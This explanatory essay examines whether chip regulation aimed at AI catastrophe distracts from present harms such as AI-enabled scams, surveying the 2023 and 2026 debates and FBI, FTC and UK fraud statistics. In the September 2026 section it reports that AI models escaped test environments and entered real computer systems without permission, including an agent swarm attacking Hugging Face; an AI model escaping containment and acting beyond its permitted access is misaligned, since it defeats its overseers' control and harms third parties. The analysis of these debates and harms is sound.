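# Does regulating GPUs to prevent AI catastrophe distract from present harms such as scams?

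## What is the dispute about, and how did it start?

People who worry about artificial intelligence disagree over which danger deserves attention first. One group, including researchers, campaigners and some heads of AI companies, thinks advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity, and part of that group wants governments to limit the chips used to train the largest models. Its critics point to scams that criminals already run with AI. Criminals clone a relative's voice to ask for bail money by phone, impersonate finance directors on video calls, and use chatbots to draw lonely people into fake romances and take their savings. The critics argue that time and money spent on preventing extinction are then unavailable to help the victims of these scams.

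Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are chips that engineers first built to draw video-game images, which takes many small calculations at once. AI models require the same kind of arithmetic in far larger amounts. To train a model, a company runs thousands of data-centre GPUs for weeks or months while software adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. Inference means running the finished model, and answering one question takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training. Engineers count that computing in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The difference between training and inference matters to the dispute because most proposed chip limits target training, whereas a fraudster who clones a voice needs only inference.

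Much of the hostility is directed at effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find where money and work do the most good. Many give to malaria prevention. Others put AI first, often because they accept longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily, or most heavily, in decisions today. On that view, reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects) matters more than almost anything else. But several people in this dispute say they fear dying within the decade, which is a reason to worry about AI even without longtermism.

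Opponents call such people "doomers". The label is usually hostile, and people who share much of the worry also use it against each other. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, urged readers to avoid "doomerism". He used the word for both the belief that doom is inevitable and a "quasi-religious" way of thinking about AI risk. By September, he was listing "doomerism" among the accusations made against his own company in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay at the centre of this autumn's argument.

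### Spring 2023

Stories about artificial beings that turn on their makers go back at least to *Frankenstein*, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the modern academic version of the fear in *Superintelligence* (2014). It remained a specialist concern until OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023.

In an open letter dated 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large technological risks, called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A week later Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and had been warning about AI for two decades, went much further in *Time* magazine. He wanted development shut down worldwide and governments to cap computing power and track GPU sales. His article was an early and very public argument for controlling chips to prevent extinction.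 In early May Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, left Google to speak freely about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Amodei.

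Researchers who study the harms of existing AI systems objected at once. The linguist Emily Bender, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and two colleagues answered the pause letter before the end of March, arguing that it focused on hypothetical dangers and ignored the harm companies were already doing with AI. In June, Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, called the extinction scenario a "ghost story" that hijacks attention. Deborah Raji, who audits algorithms, and the editors of *Nature* made similar complaints that month, as did Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, in October.

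Some of the people who made the distraction claim (the claim that concern about existential risk reduces the attention, money or law given to present harms) worked in the AI industry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, called it absurd to focus all of the public's attention on a machine takeover. Nick Clegg, then in charge of global affairs at Meta, warned against letting speculative predictions crowd out nearer problems. Both men had a commercial interest in avoiding regulation, though that does not make them wrong.

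Amodei says worry about AI catastrophe peaked in 2023 and 2024. He thinks sensationalist voices became the most prominent in those years and called for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them, which made a backlash inevitable.

### September 2026

The argument revived partly because of a series of accidents. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had escaped test environments and entered real computer systems without permission. In the worst case, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own over many steps, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

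On Tuesday 8 September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. On X he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". (Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything.) The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon's claim was narrower than the headlines. Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake, and thought that private firms should not be making this decision alone. He also raised the possibility of a temporary ban on improving model capabilities, according to the longer extracts in Free Press Journal's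 *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

The day after a junior researcher resigned, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him, which may have kept the story from fading. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, the work of making AI systems pursue what people actually want. He put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" and added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. The figure is his judgement, not a calculation, but it carried weight because he leads this work and had commercial reasons to keep quiet. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September that it was "not unreasonable". The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

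None of these claims was new, as an essayist in Prospect complained, and it is hard to say why they spread so widely this time. The essayist guesses that they were the last straw after years of growing unease. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, gives more weight to the summer's hacks, which had put loss of control in the news when it had previously been a thought experiment.

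In his essay, published on Saturday 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, and the Hugging Face attack had persuaded him that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do catastrophic damage, perhaps within six to twelve months. He proposed to "pace" the industry by placing outside evaluators inside each company, coordinating among democratic countries and eventually making a deal with China. Altman, Elon Musk and Hassabis backed him, and Altman told *Fortune* that he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 because of safety concerns.

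President Trump did not back him. At his golf resort in Ireland that weekend, Trump blamed the warnings on "negative forces", and on Monday he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", as quoted in WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). It was Trump's third rebuff in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that hasty regulation would make the United States lose the race to China. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told the companies to slow down if they wished and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He suspected they feared lawsuits. The state-run *Global Times* in Beijing treated the essay as a scheme to hold back Chinese AI.

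### October to early December 2026

The White House softened its position somewhat. At the end of September, Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", which the Associated Press described as an agreement to self-police. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord recommends steps similar to Amodei's own. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, assess its systems and safety practices. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*. That month Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, in a record-breaking debut, which made Amodei answerable to public stockholders while he was calling for the industry to slow down.

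Amodei's second essay appeared on 30 November, less than two weeks after the listing. He outlined five principles for federal legislation and announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each frontier-advancing model before using it to help improve later ones, though Business Standard noted that Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. He still considers stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable". Chips play a small part in his plan, which relies mainly on testing, inspection and waiting periods. They come in chiefly through the American export controls on China, which he wants to keep.

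The plan quickly drew criticism from opposing sides. On 1 December, a commentator at Hot Air, a conservative site, described it as a way to put auditors from the effective altruist network in charge of Anthropic's competitors. A day later, Mowshowitz (2026), who is worried about AI risk, objected in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei hardly argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

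By early December, OpenAI had agreed to admit evaluators in some form and had released a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's weekly round-up, *AI #197*. So far the states have done more than Washington to regulate AI. Lotz expected pressure for federal restrictions to grow as the balance of power in Washington shifts.

### Who stands where

Newspapers tend to describe two camps, and that picture misleads in several ways.

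People who fear that AI could cause human extinction disagree about what to do. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want work on superhuman AI to stop. Coxon thinks a temporary ban may prove necessary. Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023 but believes that spring's proposal for a pause "made little sense", because the models of the day were too weak to reveal much about dangerous AI. He writes that studying them for this purpose would have been like doing human psychology on bacteria. All of these people have been called doomers, but an argument that refutes one of them does not necessarily refute the others.

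The critics' views are at least as mixed. Bender and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, reject the framing. Stilgoe, quoted in Prospect, thinks a society that writes its rules around a "future fantasy" overlooks who really holds power and neglects the harder job of governing the technology it already has. A columnist at GZERO Media also dismisses the apocalypse and mocks the "p(doom) crowd" (p(doom) is a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe), but expects serious crises from AI-assisted hacking and bioweapons and wants an international regulator modelled on a central bank. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but disagrees about who should set the pace and does not want it to be the industry.

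Trump, Sacks and Johnson are in a separate group. They play down the warnings or resist new law because they want American companies to move fast, and none of the three spoke up for fraud victims in the September exchanges. They have little in common with Bender and Whittaker except that both groups oppose the "doomers". Counting them together would combine people who want much more regulation of today's AI with people who want almost none.

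Some of the work overlaps too. Amodei's list of dangers includes cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as well as loss of control. At Anthropic, Hubinger and his colleagues study how a superintelligence might escape human direction, while investigators track how criminals and governments use Claude. In August 2025 the investigators described a Telegram bot that helped romance scammers write to their targets. By mid-September 2026, according to GZERO Media, the company had disclosed Iranian use of its AI against American ships and Chinese use of it to monitor Uyghurs.

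## What exactly do the critics claim?

When critics call the fear of extinction a distraction, they can mean at least five different things, and they often mean several at once:

1. Campaigning about existential risk takes attention, money and lawmaking away from present harms. This is the distraction claim itself.
2. Limiting chips is the wrong way to deal with harms such as scams.
3. Talk of extinction helps AI companies.
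4. The feared catastrophe is speculative, whereas there is ample evidence of fraud.
5. Harms that are certain should therefore come first.

Researchers could in principle measure whether one concern displaces another, but measurement can't settle whether certain harms should come first, because that is partly a moral question. So a critic can be right about some of the five claims and wrong about the rest.

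The contrast between GPU rules and scams does not seem to come from any one critic. It combines points that several critics made separately, and few of them had fraud in mind. Gebru, Bender and their two co-authors, who had earlier written "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, replied to the pause letter through Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023). Their reply lists exploited workers, data theft, synthetic media and the concentration of power. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, by Alex Hanna and Bender in Scientific American, opens with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography. The Los Angeles Times column *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) cites lost jobs and the environmental damage from data centres. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction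 from its real problems* (2026), by the science writer Philip Ball, is an exception, because its list of real dangers begins with fraud.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, comes closest to contrasting GPU regulation with scams. It mentions both outlawing GPUs and scammers who use AI to manipulate people, but in separate passages and for different purposes. Fraud is still a good example for the critics' argument, because it has identifiable victims and banks can count the losses.

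### Finite attention

Richards and his co-authors, three Montreal academics and a Google vice president, also make the fullest case for the distraction claim. They wrote in the magazine *Noema* after the extinction statement of May 2023, and they object mainly to its call to make extinction a "global priority". They argue that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics can study only so many problems, and funders have to choose. Attention is limited too, and people take cues from one another about where to direct it, so public debate tends to converge on a few topics. In their view, a threat as severe as extinction will draw regulators towards rules designed for a future superintelligence, and those rules may suit other problems badly. For example, limits on releasing open models and training data make sense if the aim is to stop an AI from escaping human control, but they could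 make AI systems harder to inspect and monopolies harder to prevent.

They add that giving priority to extinction may impair work on known harms, but not the reverse. This is the weakest step in the argument. If attention is finite, an hour spent on biased hiring software is also an hour not spent on loss of control. The claim holds only if work on present harms also reduces the risk of extinction. Richards and colleagues believe it does, and point to research on detecting manipulation by AI, but they would need to show that the reduction is large enough.

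Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a similar argument in the science magazine Undark in 2023. He wrote that people can in theory attend to both immediate and long-term dangers, but that in practice money and attention are limited, as the word "priority" in the extinction statement seems to imply. He expected action against extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops led by speculative philosophers and donations to sympathetic computer science laboratories, all of which would cost very little compared with repairing the damage AI already does. But if he is right about the cost, concern about extinction diverts little money, and his complaint has to rest on lost public pressure. He also did not foresee that some of the people he criticised would ask for far more expensive measures, including controls on chips.

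Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, describe a more specific kind of displacement in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, their March 2023 reply to the pause letter. They accept that misinformation, work and safety are three of the main risks of AI. Their complaint is that for each one the letter presents a futuristic version and ignores the version that already hurts people:

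- The letter warns of machines flooding the world with propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about careless reliance on chatbots, and cite the news site CNET, which found errors in 41 of 77 financial articles it had drafted with an automated tool.
- The letter asks whether machines should take all the jobs. They point to artists whose work companies used without payment, and to workers who filtered toxic text for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour.
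- The letter fears losing control of civilisation. They fear hackers taking over AI assistants that have access to people's personal data.

These critics argue that a pause on new models would do nothing about models already in use, and that it distracts from harder proposals, such as taxing AI companies to fund the arts. This is a better argument than a general appeal to scarce attention, because it names a policy that might have lost out. But they also say that the political will for such a tax was lacking, and they do not show that the pause letter was the reason.

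Some critics cited for the distraction claim are making a different argument. Josh Marshall, who founded the news site Talking Points Memo, called extinction talk a "grandiose distraction" in 2026, but he meant a distraction from catastrophes that fall short of extinction, such as a war in which both sides include AI systems and people. His argument doesn't support putting scams first. Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab Cohere for AI, refused to sign the 2023 extinction statement partly because it was so short that a speaker could recite all of it on a panel. She told a Toronto conference organised by The Logic that she wanted a more serious discussion. Someone who ranks extinction first could share her complaint about the quality of the debate.

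Nicholas Grossman, a political scientist, made a more political version of the claim in Arc Digital in autumn 2026. He thinks existential risk deserves some attention. But he argues that societies already have proven methods for handling disruptive technology, and that apocalyptic fantasies help people who don't want to use those methods. On this account, the harm comes from opponents of regulation who welcome the distraction, whether or not the people who sincerely fear extinction intended it.

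### The wrong tool for scams

Most of the second claim also comes from Narayanan and Kapoor. The pause letter compared AI with other catastrophic technologies that societies had held back, such as human cloning. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a "containment mindset" and think it suits AI badly. Language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, the price is falling, and the know-how is widespread. By March 2023, a 4-gigabyte model based on Meta's LLaMA, roughly as capable as GPT-3, could run on a 2020 MacBook Air. Nobody can contain a file that small once people have copied it. AI Snake Oil instead proposes product safety and consumer protection, with different rules for search engines, personal assistants and medical software.

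The pause letter did not propose a limit on chips, so using the critics' argument against GPU rules extends it. This is a natural extension, since a cap on data-centre chips is also a form of containment. The extended argument is strongest for fraud, because a small model on a laptop can already write a convincing scam message, and much weaker for the largest models, which nobody can train on a laptop.

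Richards and colleagues reach a similar view of manipulation by a different argument. They accept that a superintelligence might kill people by persuading humans to build power plants or deploy weapons for it. But they think the obvious defence is to counter the manipulation that human scammers practise with AI today, by training people to recognise it and building software that catches it, as companies already do against phishing. They argue that trying to guess a superintelligence's tricks gives regulators nothing to act on.

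The four critics bring up GPUs for a different reason, to argue that most AI researchers do not really believe the danger is close. They reason that researchers who truly found extinction plausible would support outlawing GPUs and bombing data centres, which most would refuse to do. That may be a fair point about most researchers, but it does not apply to Yudkowsky, who does want governments to control GPUs.

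### Who gains, and how likely is the catastrophe?

Calo saw two reasons why AI companies might welcome talk of extinction. Addressing a hypothetical threat demands less of them than fixing biased or unreliable products, and a machine that could end the world sounds worth buying. Marx has since repeated the charge in the title of *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, and Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, thinks a decade of such talk has made the leading companies richer and more powerful. Neither Ball nor Marcus accuses those giving the warnings of lying. Ball believes that Coxon and Hubinger spoke in good faith, and says that claims about extinction can create a smokescreen whether or not anyone intends it. Because this claim is about who profits, evidence that the warnings are sincere does not refute it.

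The critics use similar language but disagree about how speculative the danger is. Hanna and Bender consider it a fantasy. Calo called the risk low and saw no obvious path from models that predict the next word to a machine with hostile intent. Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, whom the Los Angeles Times columnist quotes, says forecasts of extinction are "better understood as prophecies" because they all depend on assumptions that nobody can test. Ball says Hubinger's figure of more than 10 per cent seems "plucked out of thin air".

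Vermeer and Ball object to the methods used to estimate the risk, and their objections apply to a confident estimate of one in a million as well as to one of 10 per cent. Critics who call the catastrophe very unlikely therefore need a separate reason. Richards and colleagues argue that AI depends on people for electricity, chips, cables and repairs. Before it could do without people, machines would have to run the mines, ships, power stations and chip factories by themselves, and each step towards that would give people a chance to notice and intervene. Marcus argues that even a machine takeover need not end in extinction.

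Other critics make the distraction claim without dismissing the danger. In a 2023 tweet reproduced in Techdirt's *It's Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*, Narayanan called long-term worries "valid" but said that people had repeatedly used them to divert attention from present harms. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, state the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates automated decisions. They say they take long-term risks seriously.

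### Two routes to putting certain harms first

A mild version of the fifth claim is common. A 2025 Brookings commentary advised policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time on more urgent risks while preparing for AI that approaches human intelligence. Each stronger version rests on one of two arguments.

Richards and colleagues compare the case for acting on extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. The usual way to weigh a risk is to multiply its probability by its cost:

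expected loss = probability × cost

If the harm is infinite, any probability above zero gives an infinite expected loss. A one-in-a-billion danger then looks as urgent as a one-in-ten danger, and both outweigh every finite harm, including all the fraud in the world. The four think that a formula with this result cannot be a sensible guide to priorities. They point out that societies do not reason this way about asteroids. A large strike could end civilisation, but governments spend relatively little on preventing one because it is so unlikely.

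The objection is sound against people who rely on infinite or astronomically large stakes. It does not apply to Hubinger, because if his estimate is right, the risk would be an emergency by any ordinary calculation. The asteroid comparison is also not quite fair, since astronomers can use craters and sky surveys to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and nobody has a comparable record for superintelligence.

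AlgorithmWatch's position paper makes an argument that depends less on how likely extinction is. Loi and colleagues agree that multiplying even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by countless future lives makes every present concern look trivial, and they add a moral objection. Some ethical views treat basic rights as limits on what anyone may do, so no gain elsewhere, however large, can justify violating them. On such views, a person's right not to suffer discrimination by an algorithm would stand even if the danger of extinction were real and fairly large. They also give a cause of distraction other than limited attention. Work on present harms and work on long-term safety could help each other, they say, but not while one side uses a method that always ranks its own concern first.

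The argument about rights, however, shows only that governments must not sacrifice fraud victims for the sake of future people. A government that funds chip inspections and leaves its fraud laws unchanged has not clearly sacrificed anyone. It has failed to do more for fraud victims, and most theories of rights treat that differently from violating someone's rights.

### What depends on what

To conclude that regulating GPUs is a harmful distraction from scams, a critic has to establish three things:

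- Chip rules use up attention, money or legislative time that would otherwise go to fighting fraud.
- Chip rules would not reduce fraud much themselves.
- The loss to fraud victims matters more than any protection against catastrophe that the chip rules provide.

If any of the three claims is false, the argument fails. If work on chips takes nothing away from work on fraud, governments can do both. If chip rules substantially reduced fraud, they would be one way to address it. And if protection against catastrophe is worth more than the fraud prevention given up for it, neglecting fraud is regrettable but may be the right choice.

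The claim that chip rules are the wrong tool against scams can easily be true on its own. Someone who wants GPU limits to prevent extinction can accept that they will do little about scams, just as a supporter of nuclear inspections can accept that they will not stop burglary. The claim becomes an objection to GPU limits only when they compete with fraud rules for scarce resources, or when somebody promotes them as a remedy for fraud.

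Concern about catastrophe could displace work on present harms even if catastrophe were likely, though the displacement would then be harder to call a mistake. Concern about a wildly speculative danger could also displace nothing, for instance if the people who work on it would never have worked on fraud. Evidence about the probability of catastrophe therefore cannot settle whether concern about it crowds out other work. The rule of putting certain harms before speculative ones also depends on scarcity, since ranking two problems makes little practical difference when society can deal with both.

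Company profits are the least necessary part of the critics' argument, because an AI company can gain from a true warning, as a lock company gains from accurate reports of burglary. Nevertheless, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) puts the industry at the centre of its formal version of the "Distraction Argument". In this version, existential-risk talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while advocating self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI. A further premise is that if such talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

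The philosophers then dispute whether talk of extinction causes the effects. They suggest that interest in ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the worry. (Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is not a neutral assessment.) But the philosophers' reconstruction omits the simplest version of the critics' argument. Three of the four effects depend on the industry, whereas Richards and colleagues need only assume that regulators have limited time. Disproving the claims about companies would not refute that argument.

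### More regulation, or less?

Critics who disagree about regulation can sound identical. Gomez called extinction debates an "absurd use of our time", as quoted in Mollman's *Cohere CEO calls A.I. debates on human extinction 'absurd use'* (2023), and Gebru or Bender could have said the same. Readers can tell such critics apart by what they would have governments do instead.

| Critic | View of the extinction risk | What governments should do |
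|---|---|---|
| DAIR | Hypothetical, and the focus of a dangerous ideology | Make companies disclose training data and label synthetic media; hold builders responsible for what their systems produce |
| AI Snake Oil | Worth thinking about, but speculative | Apply product safety and consumer protection rules to each use |
| Richards and colleagues | Extremely unlikely, though possible | Prevent inappropriate uses and require transparency, without nuclear-style controls |
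| Loi and colleagues | Serious, but nobody can calculate it | Protect fundamental rights and give affected people a say |
| Ball | An apocalyptic fantasy | Legislate urgently on fraud, abusive imagery and deepfakes |
| Talking Points Memo (Marshall) | Almost beside the point | Oversee the companies and their safety precautions |

Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, shows how little you can tell about a person's politics from their forecast. In 2023 he signed the pause letter that Narayanan and Kapoor attacked, but not the extinction statement. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that he asked why people who believed in existential risk were working on AI at all. According to *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (Moriarty, 2026), he was still calling for more regulation in October 2026 and arguing that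 self-regulation and the White House's safety framework were not enough. His view on the need for binding rules is closer to that of many of the people he calls "Doomers" than to Trump's.

Libertarian critics have a different fear, that AI regulation will be authoritarian. *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, published in the magazine Reason in 2024, attacked two bills that had backers in the effective altruism movement. Neither became law. The first, a federal bill drafted by an advocacy group called the Center for AI Policy, would have created an agency to license AI systems and a registry of high-performance AI chips. It would have made it a crime to buy, sell or give away even one covered chip without the right form, and officials could have seized and destroyed hardware in a declared emergency. The second, California's Senate Bill 1047, would have required developers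 of the most expensive models to show in advance that their products could not cause critical damage.

Reason argues that such measures give the state frightening powers in response to a remote threat. That is a serious objection to a chip registry, whether or not AI-enabled scams exist. But the argument includes no plan for scams or any other present harm, and defeating the registry would leave fraud victims no better off.

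Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, stands somewhere between the two groups. He wants people to deal with present problems such as opaque algorithms that lengthen criminal sentences, and complains that those who predict doom show little interest in them. He also fears that rules inspired by fear of extinction would give control of AI to a few large companies that promise to be responsible. He compares this with the response to Facebook's privacy scandals, when reformers asked the company to guard people's data more carefully rather than to give users control over it.

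## How much harm do AI-enabled scams do today?

Most official fraud statistics do not separate scams that used AI from the rest. Americans reported losing almost $21 billion to internet crime in 2025, and about $0.9 billion of that came from complaints that mentioned AI. Actual losses to AI-enabled scams could be several times higher than $0.9 billion. They could also be lower, because some people who mention AI are only guessing that the scammer used it.

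### What AI changes in fraud

Most AI-enabled scams are old scams that now take less human labour. Fraudsters could always research a victim, write a convincing letter and keep up a false friendship for months, but all of this took a person's time. A language model writes the same messages in seconds, fluently in most major languages, so clumsy grammar no longer gives a scammer away. Investment fraudsters can quickly generate thousands of conversations that look different to each target, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* describes the same change in cryptocurrency scams, where AI has made the expensive part of running the scam cheap without changing the deception itself.

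Scammers also use cloned voices and faked video to deceive victims about who is speaking. Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* reports that criminal marketplaces sell kits that can copy a voice from as little as ten seconds of audio. Fraudsters can also fake a video of a celebrity promoting a bogus investment. The FBI describes job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, usually to get into the employer's computer network.

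INTERPOL (2026) warns that AI agents can plan and carry out an entire fraud campaign, from researching targets to demanding a ransom, but gives no figure for how often criminals use them this way. It also describes scam centres around the world that involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked and forced to defraud strangers online. The gangs would have less reason to hold these workers if software could already replace them.

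### Two video calls

The best-known deepfake fraud began in January 2024, when an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering firm Arup received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer. The message mentioned a secret transaction, and the employee suspected phishing. But the employee was convinced by a video call with deepfakes that looked and sounded like the finance chief and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million) to five bank accounts. The employee discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

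Everyone else on the call was fake. Hong Kong police believed the fraudsters had downloaded videos of the real people in advance and used AI to add false voices. Arup confirmed a few months later that it was the victim and said that nobody had broken into its computer systems. The suspicious email requesting a secret payment was a standard trick and had nearly failed, so Arup probably would not have lost the $25 million without the faked call.

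A similar attempt in Singapore in March 2025 ended better. Someone posing as a multinational company's chief financial officer contacted its finance director on WhatsApp and arranged a Zoom call with deepfakes of the company's executives. The director transferred about $499,000. When the fraudsters asked for another $1.4 million, the director became suspicious and alerted the bank, and police in Singapore and Hong Kong froze the first payment. Companies can investigate such cases using meeting records and staff who know what the real executive was doing that day, while a pensioner who took a call from someone posing as a grandson usually has only a memory of the voice.

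### Losses to all fraud

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 1,008,597 complaints from the public in 2025, with losses of $20.877 billion, 26 per cent more than in 2024. The total includes crimes such as data breaches and ransomware, but the FBI classes about 85 per cent of the losses as cyber-enabled fraud. Fake cryptocurrency investments alone cost victims $7.2 billion.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, told Congress that consumers submitted 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with losses of $15.9 billion, according to *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026), a summary of the testimony by the law firm Orrick. The FTC puts the increase over 2024 at about 25 per cent. Its database draws on nearly 180 sources, including other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans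 lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. A victim may complain to both the FBI and the FTC, so adding their totals would count some losses twice.

British figures come from banks and other payment firms rather than from victims' complaints. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the industry's trade body, records £1.28 billion stolen in 2025, 4 per cent more than the year before. This total includes money that banks later recovered. There were 4.06 million cases, each a defrauded card or account, so one person with two stolen cards counts twice. More than nine in ten cases were unauthorised payments, mostly with stolen card details. In the rest, known as authorised push payment fraud, a fraudster tricked the account holder into sending the money. Losses to authorised push payment fraud rose by 19 per cent to £576 million.

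Worldwide totals are much rougher. Interpol calls the best-known figure, $442 billion for 2025, "one estimate" and attributes it to the Global Anti-Scam Alliance, a campaigning body. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells fraud-detection software, estimates that consumers lost £430 billion (well over $500 billion). For the European Union, ASIS International's *Fraud Now Fastest Growing Area Organized Crime* gives $64.1 billion in its account of the 2026 cybercrime assessment by Europol, the EU's police agency. All these totals cover fraud with and without AI.

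Official totals also miss most victims. Law enforcement agencies believe only 2 to 6.7 per cent of fraud victims report their losses, according to *Five Fraud Stats From 2025* (2026), on the consumer site Fraud.org. Adjusting for this, the FTC estimated that Americans lost $196 billion in 2024, compared with the $12.5 billion they reported. The estimate is almost 16 times the reported total, so a modest error in the assumed reporting rate would change it by tens of billions of dollars.

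### How much of it involves AI?

The FBI published a separate count of AI-related complaints for the first time in its report on 2025, as KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) noted. There were 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. That is 2.2 per cent of all complaints and 4.3 per cent of all losses. The share varies a good deal with the type of crime:

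| Crime type, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and other confidence fraud | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
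| Employment fraud | $363 million | $13 million | 3.5% |
| Everything reported to IC3 | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

Business email compromise means tricking a company into paying a criminal, usually through a hacked or imitated email account. The Arup fraud was broadly of this kind, and its $25.6 million loss nearly equals all the AI-related losses American victims reported in this category for 2025. The voice-clone calls that worry families are also a small part of reported AI-related losses. Victims lost just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which the caller pretends to be a loved one in trouble.

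People aged 60 and over reported losing $352 million in AI-related complaints. That is 39 per cent of AI-related losses, close to their 37 per cent share of all losses. AI-enabled scams therefore do not seem to affect older people much more heavily than other internet crime does, at least among victims who complain.

For these numbers, the FBI counts a complaint as "AI Related" if the information in it "contains a reference to artificial intelligence", even without evidence that the criminal used AI. The count could therefore include someone who lost savings to a fake "AI trading" scheme run without AI, or someone who only suspected that a voice was cloned. Investment fraud makes up 71 per cent of the AI-related losses, so fake AI products could inflate the total considerably.

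The more obvious error is undercounting, because victims who don't recognise a fake can't report that AI was used. *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2025) found that participants judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80 per cent of the time. They correctly identified a cloned voice as artificial only about 60 per cent of the time, when guessing would have scored 50. The participants knew that some of the voices might be fake, so a frightened parent on a poor phone line is likely to do worse. AI-written text is even harder to detect, since a well-written message from a chatbot may look exactly like one from a competent human.

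The FBI compares the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams overall. The difference could mean that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but it is also what we would expect if most investment scams used little or no AI. We cannot tell from these two figures alone which explanation is right, so the FBI goes too far in saying that the difference demonstrates the first.

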